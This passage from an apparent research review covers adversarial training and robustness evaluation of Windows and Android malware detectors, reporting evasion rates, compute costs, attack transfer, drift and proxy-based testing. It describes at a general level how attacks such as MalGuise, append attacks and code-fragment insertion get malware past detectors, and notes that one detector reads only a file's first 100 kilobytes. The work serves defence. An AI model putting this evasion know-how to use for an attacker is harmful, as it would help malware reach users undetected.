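A full AutoRobust training session took 45 hours on average, on equipment with 32 processor cores. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues estimate that the same session would take about seven years if every change required a new sandbox run. With m changes per round, 15 rounds and 150 seconds per run, the time in hours is

$$T = m \times 15 \times \frac{150}{3600}$$

For 50,000 changes per round this gives 31,250 hours (3.6 years), and for 200,000 it gives 125,000 hours (14.3 years), assuming the runs take place one after another. More virtual machines would shorten the wait. A defender could also run the program after every hundred changes instead of after each one, but the agent would then learn from much less feedback. Simulation would still save a great deal of computation.

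The 45 hours do not include producing the original reports. Each of the 26,200 programs had to run once, which would take about 45 days on a single virtual machine. But this kind of detector needs those reports for ordinary training anyway.

McFadden and colleagues don't report REPLICANT's computing time. Each simulated change probably takes very little, since they hardened 560 detectors for 15 rounds each. With the settings they list, one agent can try up to 2.5 million changes during its training (50 updates, each with 500 attempts of up to 100 steps). If building an app took only ten seconds, building one after every change could take 289 days for a single round.

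### Do the simulated changes match real programs?

Neither study tested its simulated changes on a large number of real programs. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues modified the sandbox's monitoring software to make the changes while a program was running, and checked a handful of the resulting records by hand. This showed that the changes could occur in a live run without disrupting the malware. However, they did not produce altered malware files, and they checked too few records to estimate how often a long series of changes would fail.

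One example in the paper suggests that some simulated changes would fail in a real program. The altered report contains a file path of roughly 600 characters, with more than 60 nested folders. Windows programs normally cannot use paths longer than 260 characters, so the real program might have failed to create that file.

McFadden and colleagues applied the recorded effects to feature vectors and do not report building or running any altered app. Their success rates therefore measure how often the altered vectors fooled a detector. The argument for treating these vectors as real programs relies on the earlier work with code fragments, and an independent test has since found problems with that work.

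In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) ran the attack code by Pierazzi and colleagues on 100 malicious apps. Against a DREBIN detector, the original code built only four altered apps, none of which ran properly. After two repairs, it built all 100. Scano and colleagues then ran 50 of these on a phone and compared their behaviour with the originals'. None crashed, but only 32 passed the full comparison according to the results table (the text gives 38). The software tools, rather than the attack, may have caused some of these failures. Scano and colleagues also saw failures in four of 50 apps altered by their own method. They attribute two to the tool that disassembles apps for rebuilding and two to the testing tool, which could not fully reconstruct the record of function calls.

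For training, the accuracy of the recorded effects matters more than whether every app runs. Scano and colleagues found that the records left out many side effects, because inserting a fragment also brought in supporting code. Against the DREBIN detector, the records predicted an average of 5.0 changed features, but the apps had 20.7. Against SecSVM, the prediction was 13.3 and the actual number was 26.6. The attack still evaded both detectors despite the extra changes.

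The test did not include REPLICANT, whose records may be more accurate. But if they have similar gaps, a detector hardened on the simulated vectors has trained on smaller changes than real apps would contain. The missing features could make real attacks easier or harder to detect, depending on how the detector weights them.

A defender could check the predictions by building a small sample of the altered apps. At 100 seconds each, 200 apps would take less than six hours to build. Comparing their actual feature vectors with the predicted ones would show which records were wrong, and the defender could correct them before the next round of training.

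## Robustness to changes left out of training

Even a perfectly accurate simulation covers only the changes the defender thought to include, and an attacker can use others. A hardened detector may have learned something general about misleading content, or only how to recognise the changes it was trained on.

### Other changes to Windows files

Lucas, Pai and colleagues used an existing attack tool, which combines seven kinds of change, to test the raw-byte detector they had trained on in-place, displacement and append attacks together. The tool's changes include renaming a file's sections, adding new sections, adding bytes to existing ones, and breaking the checksum, a number used to detect accidental damage to a file. They ran the tool separately against the hardened detector and the original MalConv, using the same 100 malicious files as in their other tests.

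The hardened detector classified an average of 49% of the altered malware correctly, compared with 23% for the original detector. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 26 points, even with only 100 files. But counting the tool among the attacks would lower the hardened detector's robustness from 0.67 to 0.49.

The true figure may be somewhat better, because five of the seven changes sometimes broke the file. A broken file that passes as benign counts as an evasion in this test but would do no harm. The study also gives only one average for all the changes. Adding bytes to a section resembles the append attack, so the detector may have resisted that change well and gained little against the rest.

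### Training on PGD, facing MalGuise

In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino used two attacks with much less in common. They trained versions of a Windows malware detector on one attack or the other and tested every version against both.

The detector, AdvDA, turns each file into an image and classifies it with a neural network first trained on photographs. Its operators update it every month using a fixed set of files, whose malware dates from March to May 2024, and 500 newly labelled files from the latest month. AdvDA also learns to represent old and new files in similar ways, so that it can apply what it learned from the many old files to the few new ones. The researchers tested each version on the following month's malware, from August to December 2024.

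One attack, PGD, changed each pixel by up to 2 or up to 8 steps on a scale of 255. It produces only an altered image, not a working program. The other, MalGuise, alters the program itself by rerouting some of its function calls through added code. It has access only to the detector's score and can enlarge the file by at most 5%.

For a fair comparison, the researchers attacked only malware that all nine versions of the detector had caught. The table shows the undefended version and four of the eight hardened ones. The PGD-trained versions here learned from altered copies of both old and new files. Attack success is averaged over five months and three thresholds, at which the detector wrongly flags 0.5%, 1% and 2% of benign files.

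| Training examples | PGD attack, up to 8 steps | MalGuise attack | Unaltered malware caught | Time per monthly update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 hours |
| PGD, up to 2 steps | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% | 0.90 hours |
| PGD, up to 8 steps | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% | 0.90 hours |
| MalGuise, new malware only | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 hours |
| MalGuise, old and new malware | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.40 hours |

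Training on MalGuise gave no protection against PGD, and training on PGD gave no reliable protection against MalGuise. MalGuise succeeded between 10.2% and 15.0% of the time against the six PGD-trained versions, and 12.9% of the time against the undefended version. The undefended version's monthly results had a standard deviation of 8.8 points, so the differences could easily be noise.

The failure of PGD training is the more worrying of the two for a defender, because MalGuise produces programs that an attacker could use. Li and colleagues attribute the failure to the shape of the changes, since PGD alters every pixel slightly while MalGuise alters only a few places in the file. However, MalGuise was already a weak attack on this detector before PGD training, which left little room for improvement. A detector as vulnerable as MalConv, which MalGuise evaded more than 90% of the time, would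 have made a more revealing test.

Robustness also depended on the size of the changes. The detector trained on PGD changes of up to 2 steps missed 3.2% of attacks of that size, but 75.9% when attackers could use up to 8 steps. Raw-byte detectors trained on small append attacks lost their protection more gradually as attackers appended more bytes.

Li and colleagues suggest running a PGD-trained and a MalGuise-trained detector side by side and flagging a file if either classifies it as malware. They have not tested this. An attacker would have to fool both detectors at once, but the combined system would produce every false alarm that either one produces.

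### Holding back half of the attacker's changes

Poor transfer between PGD and MalGuise is perhaps unsurprising, because they differ so much. McFadden and colleagues tested detectors against unfamiliar changes of the same kind as those used in training. They hardened their seven Android detectors using only half of the 3,143 code fragments available for the DREBIN features. Then they attacked each detector six times, first with the same half and then adding another tenth of the full set each time.

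The REPLICANT attack evaded the REPLICANT-trained detectors 8.7% of the time when limited to the half of the changes used in training, and 91.3% of the time with the full set. For detectors trained on APG, the greedy attack, the evasion rate rose from 49.5% to 96.1%. The detectors with more varied training did better at every step, but with the full set their lead was only about five points and neither set of detectors resisted the attack well.

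For example, suppose a simplified linear detector gives a malicious app a score of 3 and flags any app that scores above 0. After adversarial training, it ignores the features added by the fragments used in training, so those fragments no longer change the score. It still treats other features, which those fragments never added, as signs of a benign app. If two new fragments each add one such feature with a weight of −2, the score falls to −1 and the detector doesn't flag the app.

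This result looks far worse than the one for the raw-byte detector, but the Android attacker was stronger. It had full access to the detector and about 1,570 unfamiliar fragments to search through, whereas the Windows tool offered seven kinds of change. The raw-byte detector may also have learned a more general defense, since giving less weight to blocks of misleading bytes helps against many different blocks.

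Approximate examples could have an advantage here, because a defender who changes feature vectors directly can switch on features that no fragment in the collection would add. Bostani, Zhao and colleagues improved robustness to unfamiliar kinds of change by using vectors with learned limits. Nobody appears to have tried such vectors in the half-set experiment, where the attacker is much stronger.

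### How detectors age

Ordinary software and malware both change over time, so a detector will have to classify unfamiliar files even if nobody attacks it. Researchers call this concept drift. Attackers cause some of this drift because they watch what detectors catch. *Trident* (2026), a study of malware detection with language models, cites a finding that malware developers often submit early versions of their programs to public detection tools.

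Detection rates can fall steeply on malware newer than the training data. The Android detectors that McFadden and colleagues trained on apps from 2021 missed 35.6% of other malware from that year, 63.8% of malware from 2022, 86.6% from 2023 and 95.0% from 2024. These figures are averages over undefended detectors, tested without evasion attacks.

One reason is that most Android detectors can use only a fixed list of features. In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) found that 85% of the distinct features in the test period of the same collection of apps had never appeared in the training year. These include web addresses and component names. The usual list of 10,000 features covers only about 27% of what a typical app contains.

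Detectors also become easier to evade as they age. In the black-box tests, REPLICANT evaded detection for 70.0% of malware from the detectors' training year, 78.7% from the following year, and 95.4% from three years later. These rates count only malware that the detectors caught before the attack. Malicious apps from later years probably resemble the training data less, so they need less modification to evade detection.

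### Updating with and without adversarial examples

The usual remedy for drift is active learning, in which experts label a selection of new files and the detector trains on them. In the Android experiments, each detector received labels each month for the 400 apps it was least certain about. McFadden and colleagues tested whether these updates preserved the effects of adversarial training over three years.

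They compared five approaches. In the last, called robust active learning, a new REPLICANT agent attacks the current detector each month using that month's malware. They then update the detector with the evasive examples the agent finds and the newly labelled apps. The table gives averages over time, and its attack column shows results against an attacker with access to the detector's scores.

| Approach | F1 score over time | Attack success over time |
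|---|---|---|
| No updates, no adversarial training | 26.7 | 99.9% |
| Monthly updates on new samples | 49.8 | 98.2% |
| Adversarial training once, no updates | 29.5 | 0.1% |
| Adversarial training once, then monthly updates on new samples | 47.9 | 19.4% |
| Monthly updates with fresh adversarial examples | 49.0 | 0.6% |

Updating the detectors on new samples alone nearly doubled their F1 score, but attacks on them then succeeded 98.2% of the time. Adding fresh adversarial examples to the update reduced the attack success rate to 0.6% and lowered the F1 score by less than a point.

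The first group never had adversarial training, while the detectors that received fresh examples appear to have started out hardened, so the two groups differ in more than their monthly updates. The fairer comparison is with the fourth row, where detectors hardened once and then updated on new samples let through 19.4% of attacks. Ordinary retraining had evidently undone part of the earlier hardening, even though the attacker had learned nothing new.

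The attackers in this experiment were fixed policies that learned to evade detection during the original training period and did not adapt as the detectors changed, so the 0.6% is probably too optimistic. In the earlier hardening experiment, new agents trained against the hardened detectors succeeded 9.9% of the time, while the fixed policies in this experiment succeeded only 0.1% of the time against detectors hardened in the same way. The two experiments covered different periods, but the gap suggests that much of the apparent protection depends on attackers not adapting.

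An older experiment shows what can happen when the attacker adapts too. *Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN* (2017) used a neural network, MalGAN, to generate evasive malware features. After training on these examples, the detector caught all of them. The researchers then retrained MalGAN against the updated detector, which again detected hardly any of the malware. Retraining MalGAN took much less time than the original training. The experiment is too old to show how current detectors would perform, but a fair test of monthly hardening would also let the attacker retrain.

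### The recurring expense

If adversarial training has to continue for as long as the detector is in use, the computing time needed for each example matters much more. Retraining the raw-byte detector from scratch on all three attacks every month would take roughly 2,100 CPU-days a year. Doing the same for the best GreedyBlock detector would occupy one server for about 130 days a year. A sensible defender would continue training the existing detector instead of starting again, and robust active learning needs only one round of attacks a month, compared with fifteen for the original hardening.

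Choosing which files to attack can save more time than choosing a faster attack. In the AdvDA study, running MalGuise on the latest month's malware took about half an hour with 30 workers, and the whole update took 0.76 hours. Attacking the old malware as well took another 17.66 hours each month. The extra examples lowered MalGuise's success rate only from 5.1% to 3.2%, while the detector's catch rate on unaltered malware fell from 70.0% to 31.3%. Li and colleagues attribute this fall to replacing the unaltered old malware with altered versions that resembled neither ordinary files nor the new month's malware.

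An update with PGD examples took 0.90 hours, slightly longer than one with MalGuise examples from new malware only, and it did not protect against MalGuise. The PGD update did use less computation, since running the MalGuise attacks for half an hour on 30 workers amounts to about 15 worker-hours. That is still a modest amount of computation for a monthly update, and the resulting MalGuise examples gave protection against a real attack.

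Experts also have to keep labeling new files, and generating adversarial examples with less computation doesn't reduce that work. *Trident* describes active learning as effective but slow and expensive because of this labeling. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) therefore compares regular retraining with retraining only when a separate program detects drift. Waiting for drift could save work in months with little drift, but it might also leave a hardened detector exposed for longer, because a new kind of evasion may affect too few files to register as drift.

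Cheap examples are most attractive when a new malware family appears and the defender has only a few samples. *Phantomware* generates feature vectors for this situation by moving benign ones towards the new family:

$$\tilde m=g+\alpha\Delta$$

Here g is the vector of a benign file, and Δ points from the average benign vector towards the average vector of the new malware, with more weight on the numbers that best separate the two. The method draws α at random between 0.1 and 1, so some of the resulting vectors stay close to benign files and others move most of the way to the malware. Preparing the vectors for one family took about six minutes, while running eleven real attacks on the family's five known samples took about 655 minutes.

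MalConv had missed at least one file in 23 of the 57 families. After extra training for those 23, it detected 558 of the 570 later variants across all 57 families, up from 510. Training on the output of the eleven attacks worked about as well for most families. But the false positive rate rose from below 1% to between 1% and 8% after training on the generated vectors, so part of the gain may come from flagging more files. A defender who repeated this training for every new family would also have to keep false alarms from building up.

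Approximate adversarial examples take little computing to produce, but training on more of them may not help if they cover the wrong changes. A defender could add PGD examples every month, see PGD's success rate fall, and remain as exposed to MalGuise as before. Gaps in a collection of simulated changes would likewise carry over from one update to the next. Another thousand examples built from the same half of the fragments would not have prepared the Android detectors for the other half.

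### A detector that additions cannot fool

Against attacks that only add material, a defender may be able to skip adversarial training by using a monotonic detector, whose malware score never falls when a feature is added. Earlier monotonic detectors tended to lose too much performance on ordinary detection, and Herzog and colleagues designed MalSets to reduce that loss.

MalSets uses a general text encoder to turn the name of each feature into a list of numbers, so it can also read features that did not exist when it was trained. A small neural network converts each list into a set of signals. For each signal j, MalSets keeps the highest value found anywhere in the app, then computes the score as a weighted sum:

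$$r_j(S)=\max_{s\in S}\phi_j(s),\qquad f(S)=\sum_j w_j\,r_j(S)+b,\qquad w_j\ge 0$$

S is the set of features in the app, φⱼ(s) is the value that feature s gives to signal j, and b is a constant. Adding a feature can only raise a signal's maximum or leave it unchanged, and since no weight is negative, the score can't fall. For example, if one feature gives a signal a value of 0.9, adding a thousand features that give it 0.1 leaves the maximum at 0.9.

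MalSets keeps its weights from becoming negative, even after monthly updates, so adding code to an app cannot lower its malware score. This includes additions that nobody has thought of yet. None of the five attacks in the study, which could add up to 100 code fragments to an app, evaded MalSets, and it had the highest F1 score under attack of all the detectors tested. It needs monthly labels to keep up with new malware, but no adversarial examples.

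The guarantee holds only if every original feature remains visible after the attack. Herzog and colleagues acknowledge that attacks that remove or obscure features are feasible, but leave them out of scope. Many Windows detectors also use sizes, proportions and byte counts, which additions can raise or lower, so the method would cover only some of the features those detectors use.

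## Testing robustness at lower cost

Most detectors have no guarantee like that of MalSets, so a defender can measure their robustness only by attacking them with malware that still works. Faster training adds to this work because it produces more detectors to test. Lucas, Lin and colleagues trained 375 GreedyBlock models without making any real adversarial examples, but then had to attack all 375 to find the one with a robustness of 0.83.

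### What a full test takes

In their 2023 test, Lucas, Pai and colleagues ran seven attacks (counting each budget separately) five times on each of 100 malicious files, for a total of 3,500 runs per detector. The table combines these numbers with the average times measured in 2024.

| Attack | Runs per detector | Time per run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-place | 500 | 908 seconds | 454,000 seconds |
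| Displacement | 1,500 | 487 seconds | 730,500 seconds |
| Append | 1,500 | about 5 seconds | 7,500 seconds |

This comes to about 1.2 million seconds, or 14 days. Lucas, Lin and colleagues report a higher average for the 2023 detectors, about 1.5 million seconds (17 days) of computation. Training the best GreedyBlock detector took only 929,000 seconds. Robust detectors also tend to take the longest to test, because fewer attacks on them succeed early.

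Testing 375 detectors at 1.5 million seconds each would take almost 18 years of processor time. The researchers needed several months to attack their whole pool. Afterwards, they used the results to check whether they could have found the best detector with fewer attacks.

### Measurements in place of attacks

They looked for robustness proxies, quantities that take little computation to measure and tend to rise or fall with robustness. They tried 20 proxies in three groups.

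The largest group describes how a detector's verdict depends on individual bytes. Earlier work on images had found that robust classifiers have smoother decision boundaries, and that the pixels they rely on are more often part of the object itself. Lucas and colleagues expected something similar for malware. They measured each byte's influence in two ways, with the plain gradient and with integrated gradients, and summarised the results for each detector. If a file has n bytes with influences a₁ to aₙ, three of the summaries are

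$$\lVert a\rVert_2=\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2},\qquad \lVert a\rVert_\infty=\max_i |a_i|,\qquad \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}|a_{i+1}-a_i|$$

The first measures the overall size of the influences, the second the largest single influence, and the third how much influence changes from one byte to the next. Suppose a file has four bytes, and each has an influence of 0.25 on one detector's verdict. The three values are then 0.5, 0.25 and 0. If the influences on a second detector's verdict are 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.1, they still add up to 1, but the three values rise to about 0.72, 0.7 and 0.4. The second detector depends heavily on one byte, and an attacker who can change that byte may be able to change the verdict.

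Two further measures test this dependence directly. The first blanks out a file's bytes, starting with the most influential, and records how the malware score falls. The area under the resulting curve is small if blanking a few bytes changes the verdict. The second starts with an empty file and adds the original file's bytes in the same order.

The second group contains the append attack's success rate at each budget and the average of these rates. The attack is fast, and the 2023 experiments had shown that robustness to one attack often carries over partly to another. The last group contains two measures of ordinary performance, the clean detection rate and the score threshold at which the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of benign files.

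### From measurements to a prediction

To turn these measurements into a prediction, a defender first needs some detectors whose robustness is already known from real attacks. Lucas and colleagues fitted a linear regression to such a set:

$$\hat R=\beta_0+\beta_1p_1+\beta_2p_2+\dots+\beta_kp_k$$

R̂ is the predicted robustness, p₁ to pₖ are the proxies, and the β values are weights chosen to make the predictions close to the measured results. For example, the only proxy might be the append attack's success rate, with β₀ = 0.9 and a weight of −0.8. A detector that let through 25% of append attacks would then have a predicted robustness of 0.9 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.7.

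With 20 overlapping proxies and only a few dozen detectors, a regression can easily fit chance patterns. The researchers therefore added proxies one at a time, always choosing the one that most improved the predictions, and stopped when none helped. They also penalised large weights.

Every reported predictor used the append attack's success in some form. None used the byte-to-byte measure of smoothness, although smoothness was part of the original motivation. That measure may have added little to the other gradient measures, several of which were useful.

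### Three ways to search the pool

Lucas and colleagues tried three search procedures. Each one attacks some of the detectors, uses the results to fit the predictor, and then attacks the detectors with the highest predicted robustness.

The pool covered five values each for the GreedyBlock budget and two kinds of dropout. The first procedure uses only three values of each, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations, or 81 models over the three training passes. The researchers fitted the predictor to these models and ranked the other 294. Attacking the top tenth of the ranking adds 29 models, for a total of 110.

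In the second procedure, the researchers first discarded every model with a clean detection rate below 80%, since nobody would deploy one. This left 246 models. The researchers attacked a random fifth of them (49) to fit the predictor, then used it to rank the remaining 197 and attacked the top 20, so they attacked 69 models in total.

The third procedure also saves training time. The researchers trained the 27 combinations from the first procedure for all three passes and used them to fit the predictor. They trained the other 98 combinations for one pass, then dropped any that failed the 80% standard or fell in the less promising half by predicted robustness. This left 28. A second pass and another round of selection left 12, which they trained for a third pass. The total number of training passes was

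$$27\times3+70\times1+16\times2+12\times3=219$$

| Search | Models attacked | Training passes | Best robustness found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack everything | 375 | 375 | 0.83 |
| Subset of settings | 110 | 375 | 0.83 |
| Discard poor detectors first | 69 | 375 | 0.83 |
| Stop unpromising training early | 50 | 219 | 0.83 |

The procedures required attacking 71% to 87% fewer models. The paper also says that the first two skip the attack for more than 90% of models, but that figure excludes the models needed to fit the predictor. At 1.5 million seconds per test, even 50 models take about 870 days of processor time. A laboratory running 140 workers in parallel could finish in about a week, but a small team with one server would still find it hard.

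The approach also worked on AvastNet, the other raw-byte detector in the study. With the second procedure and a pool of 101 models, the model predicted to be most robust was also the most robust under attack. *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2025) had similar success with language models. It ranked them by how often they complied with plain harmful requests, and this ranking closely matched their ranking under six much slower attacks.

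### When a proxy is part of the answer

The predictions for MalConv look very accurate. Pearson's correlation coefficient between predicted and measured robustness was 0.92 in the first procedure and 0.91 in the second. The coefficient is 1 when two quantities lie exactly on a rising line and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

This agreement arises partly because robustness is defined by the most successful attack alone. Against the best GreedyBlock detector, that was the append attack with a 5% budget. The success rate of that attack is also one of the proxies, so the regression's inputs included the number that determined this detector's robustness.

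Predictions of the two slow attacks are a better test, because the proxies did not include their results. The correlation for the in-place attack was 0.96 in the first procedure and 0.81 in the second, and for displacement it was 0.86 and 0.79. These correlations are still strong, and they show that the proxies help predict the results of attacks without running them.

Lucas and colleagues note that a defender who stops testing early cannot know whether a better detector remains untested. But a detector that lets through 30% of append attacks cannot have a robustness above 0.70, however well it resists other attacks. Once a search has found a detector with a robustness of 0.83, the defender can therefore rule out every other model for which any append attack succeeds more than 17% of the time. Running the append attacks on all 375 models would take about 33 days of processor time, less than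 two full tests. The defender would then need to run the slow attacks only on the remaining models, though the paper does not report how many there would be.

### Why the predictor could not rank the finalists

In the third procedure, the correlation between predicted and measured robustness was 0.86 after the first pass, 0.64 after the second and 0.06 among the 12 finalists. The predictor worked well for removing weak detectors but was almost useless for choosing among the finalists.

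Such a fall is normal when a selection process leaves a group of similar candidates. If the prediction errors are unrelated to true robustness, the correlation is

$$r=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+e^2}}$$

where σ is the spread (standard deviation) of true robustness in the group and e is the typical size of the errors. Suppose e is 0.12. In a varied pool with σ = 0.25, the correlation is 0.90. Among finalists with σ = 0.03, it is only 0.24, although the predictions are as accurate as before. The errors have become large compared with the differences that the predictor has to detect.

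Statisticians call this range restriction, and it is a familiar problem in university admissions. Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe (2017), in *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*, simulated 1,000 applicants and admitted the top fifth by a combination of test scores and school grades. The correlation between test scores and later success was 0.57 among all applicants but 0.37 among those admitted, mostly because of range restriction. Judging the test by the second figure would understate its value for selection.

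For the same reason, the correlation of 0.06 does not mean that the proxies failed as a filter. It is also very imprecise, because with only 12 detectors the true correlation could plausibly lie between about −0.5 and 0.6. Some of the disagreement may also be unpredictable noise from the small set of test files.

The high correlations in the full pool don't justify trusting the predictor's choice among the finalists. A defender should attack all 12, which would raise the number of models attacked in the third procedure from 50 to at most 62. Testing the winner again on fresh files would take about 17 more days of computation.

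### Other detectors and other attacks

Lucas and colleagues fitted and tested each predictor on GreedyBlock models, so the relationships it relies on may not hold for other kinds of training. For example, the best displacement-trained and Greedy-trained detectors were about equally vulnerable to append attacks with a 5% budget, but displacement attacks succeeded 11% of the time against the displacement-trained detector and 79% of the time against the Greedy-trained one. A predictor that relied mainly on the append attack would wrongly predict similar success rates for displacement attacks on the two detectors.

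The researchers point out that the proxies can be adapted to other attacks by refitting the regression to learn new weights. This requires results from the new attack on enough detectors, which was at least 49 in the second procedure. MalGuise, which reroutes a program's function calls, would be an obvious attack to try. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* describes it as more successful than either the in-place or the displacement attack. PGD would have been a poor proxy for MalGuise in that study's experiments, since training that sharply reduced PGD's success made no reliable difference to MalGuise's.

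Gradient-based proxies can also mislead, because a small gradient may mean either that a detector is hard to fool or only that its gradient gives an attacker no useful direction. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) showed that the second case made CLEVER, a robustness score, overestimate how large a change is needed to fool an image classifier. Adding the append attack to the proxies would not reliably expose this problem, because it also follows the gradient, as do the two slow attacks.

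Attacks that need only the detector's output avoid this difficulty. In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte and colleagues ran such attacks on malware from a set of 5,000 unpacked programs, allowing up to 500 queries per attack. They also tested every altered file on all the other detectors. Reusing files takes little computation, and it was the only practical test for detectors that classify many damaged copies or pieces of each file.

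A reused file that evades a detector reveals a real weakness, but failure to evade it is weak evidence of robustness, because an attack adapted to the new detector often succeeds where reused files do not. Ponte and colleagues acknowledge that their method may have favoured the detectors they could not attack directly, although none of these matched the two most robust detectors in the benchmark.

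One of those two, a neural network called BBDnn, shows why the choice of attack matters even in a direct test. It scored 0.79 out of 1 for robustness, but it reads only the first 100 kilobytes of a file. Ponte and colleagues suspect that their attacks added much of their material after that point, where it could not affect the result. An attack that accounted for this limit might do much better.

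A mathematical proof can replace attacks in testing robustness to a defined set of changes, and *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* gives one for monotonic detectors. Other robustness certificates take a lot of computation. Ponte and colleagues did not measure how often the guarantee held for the detectors that vote over copies of a file with randomly deleted bytes, because the estimate would have required about 4,000 copies of each file.
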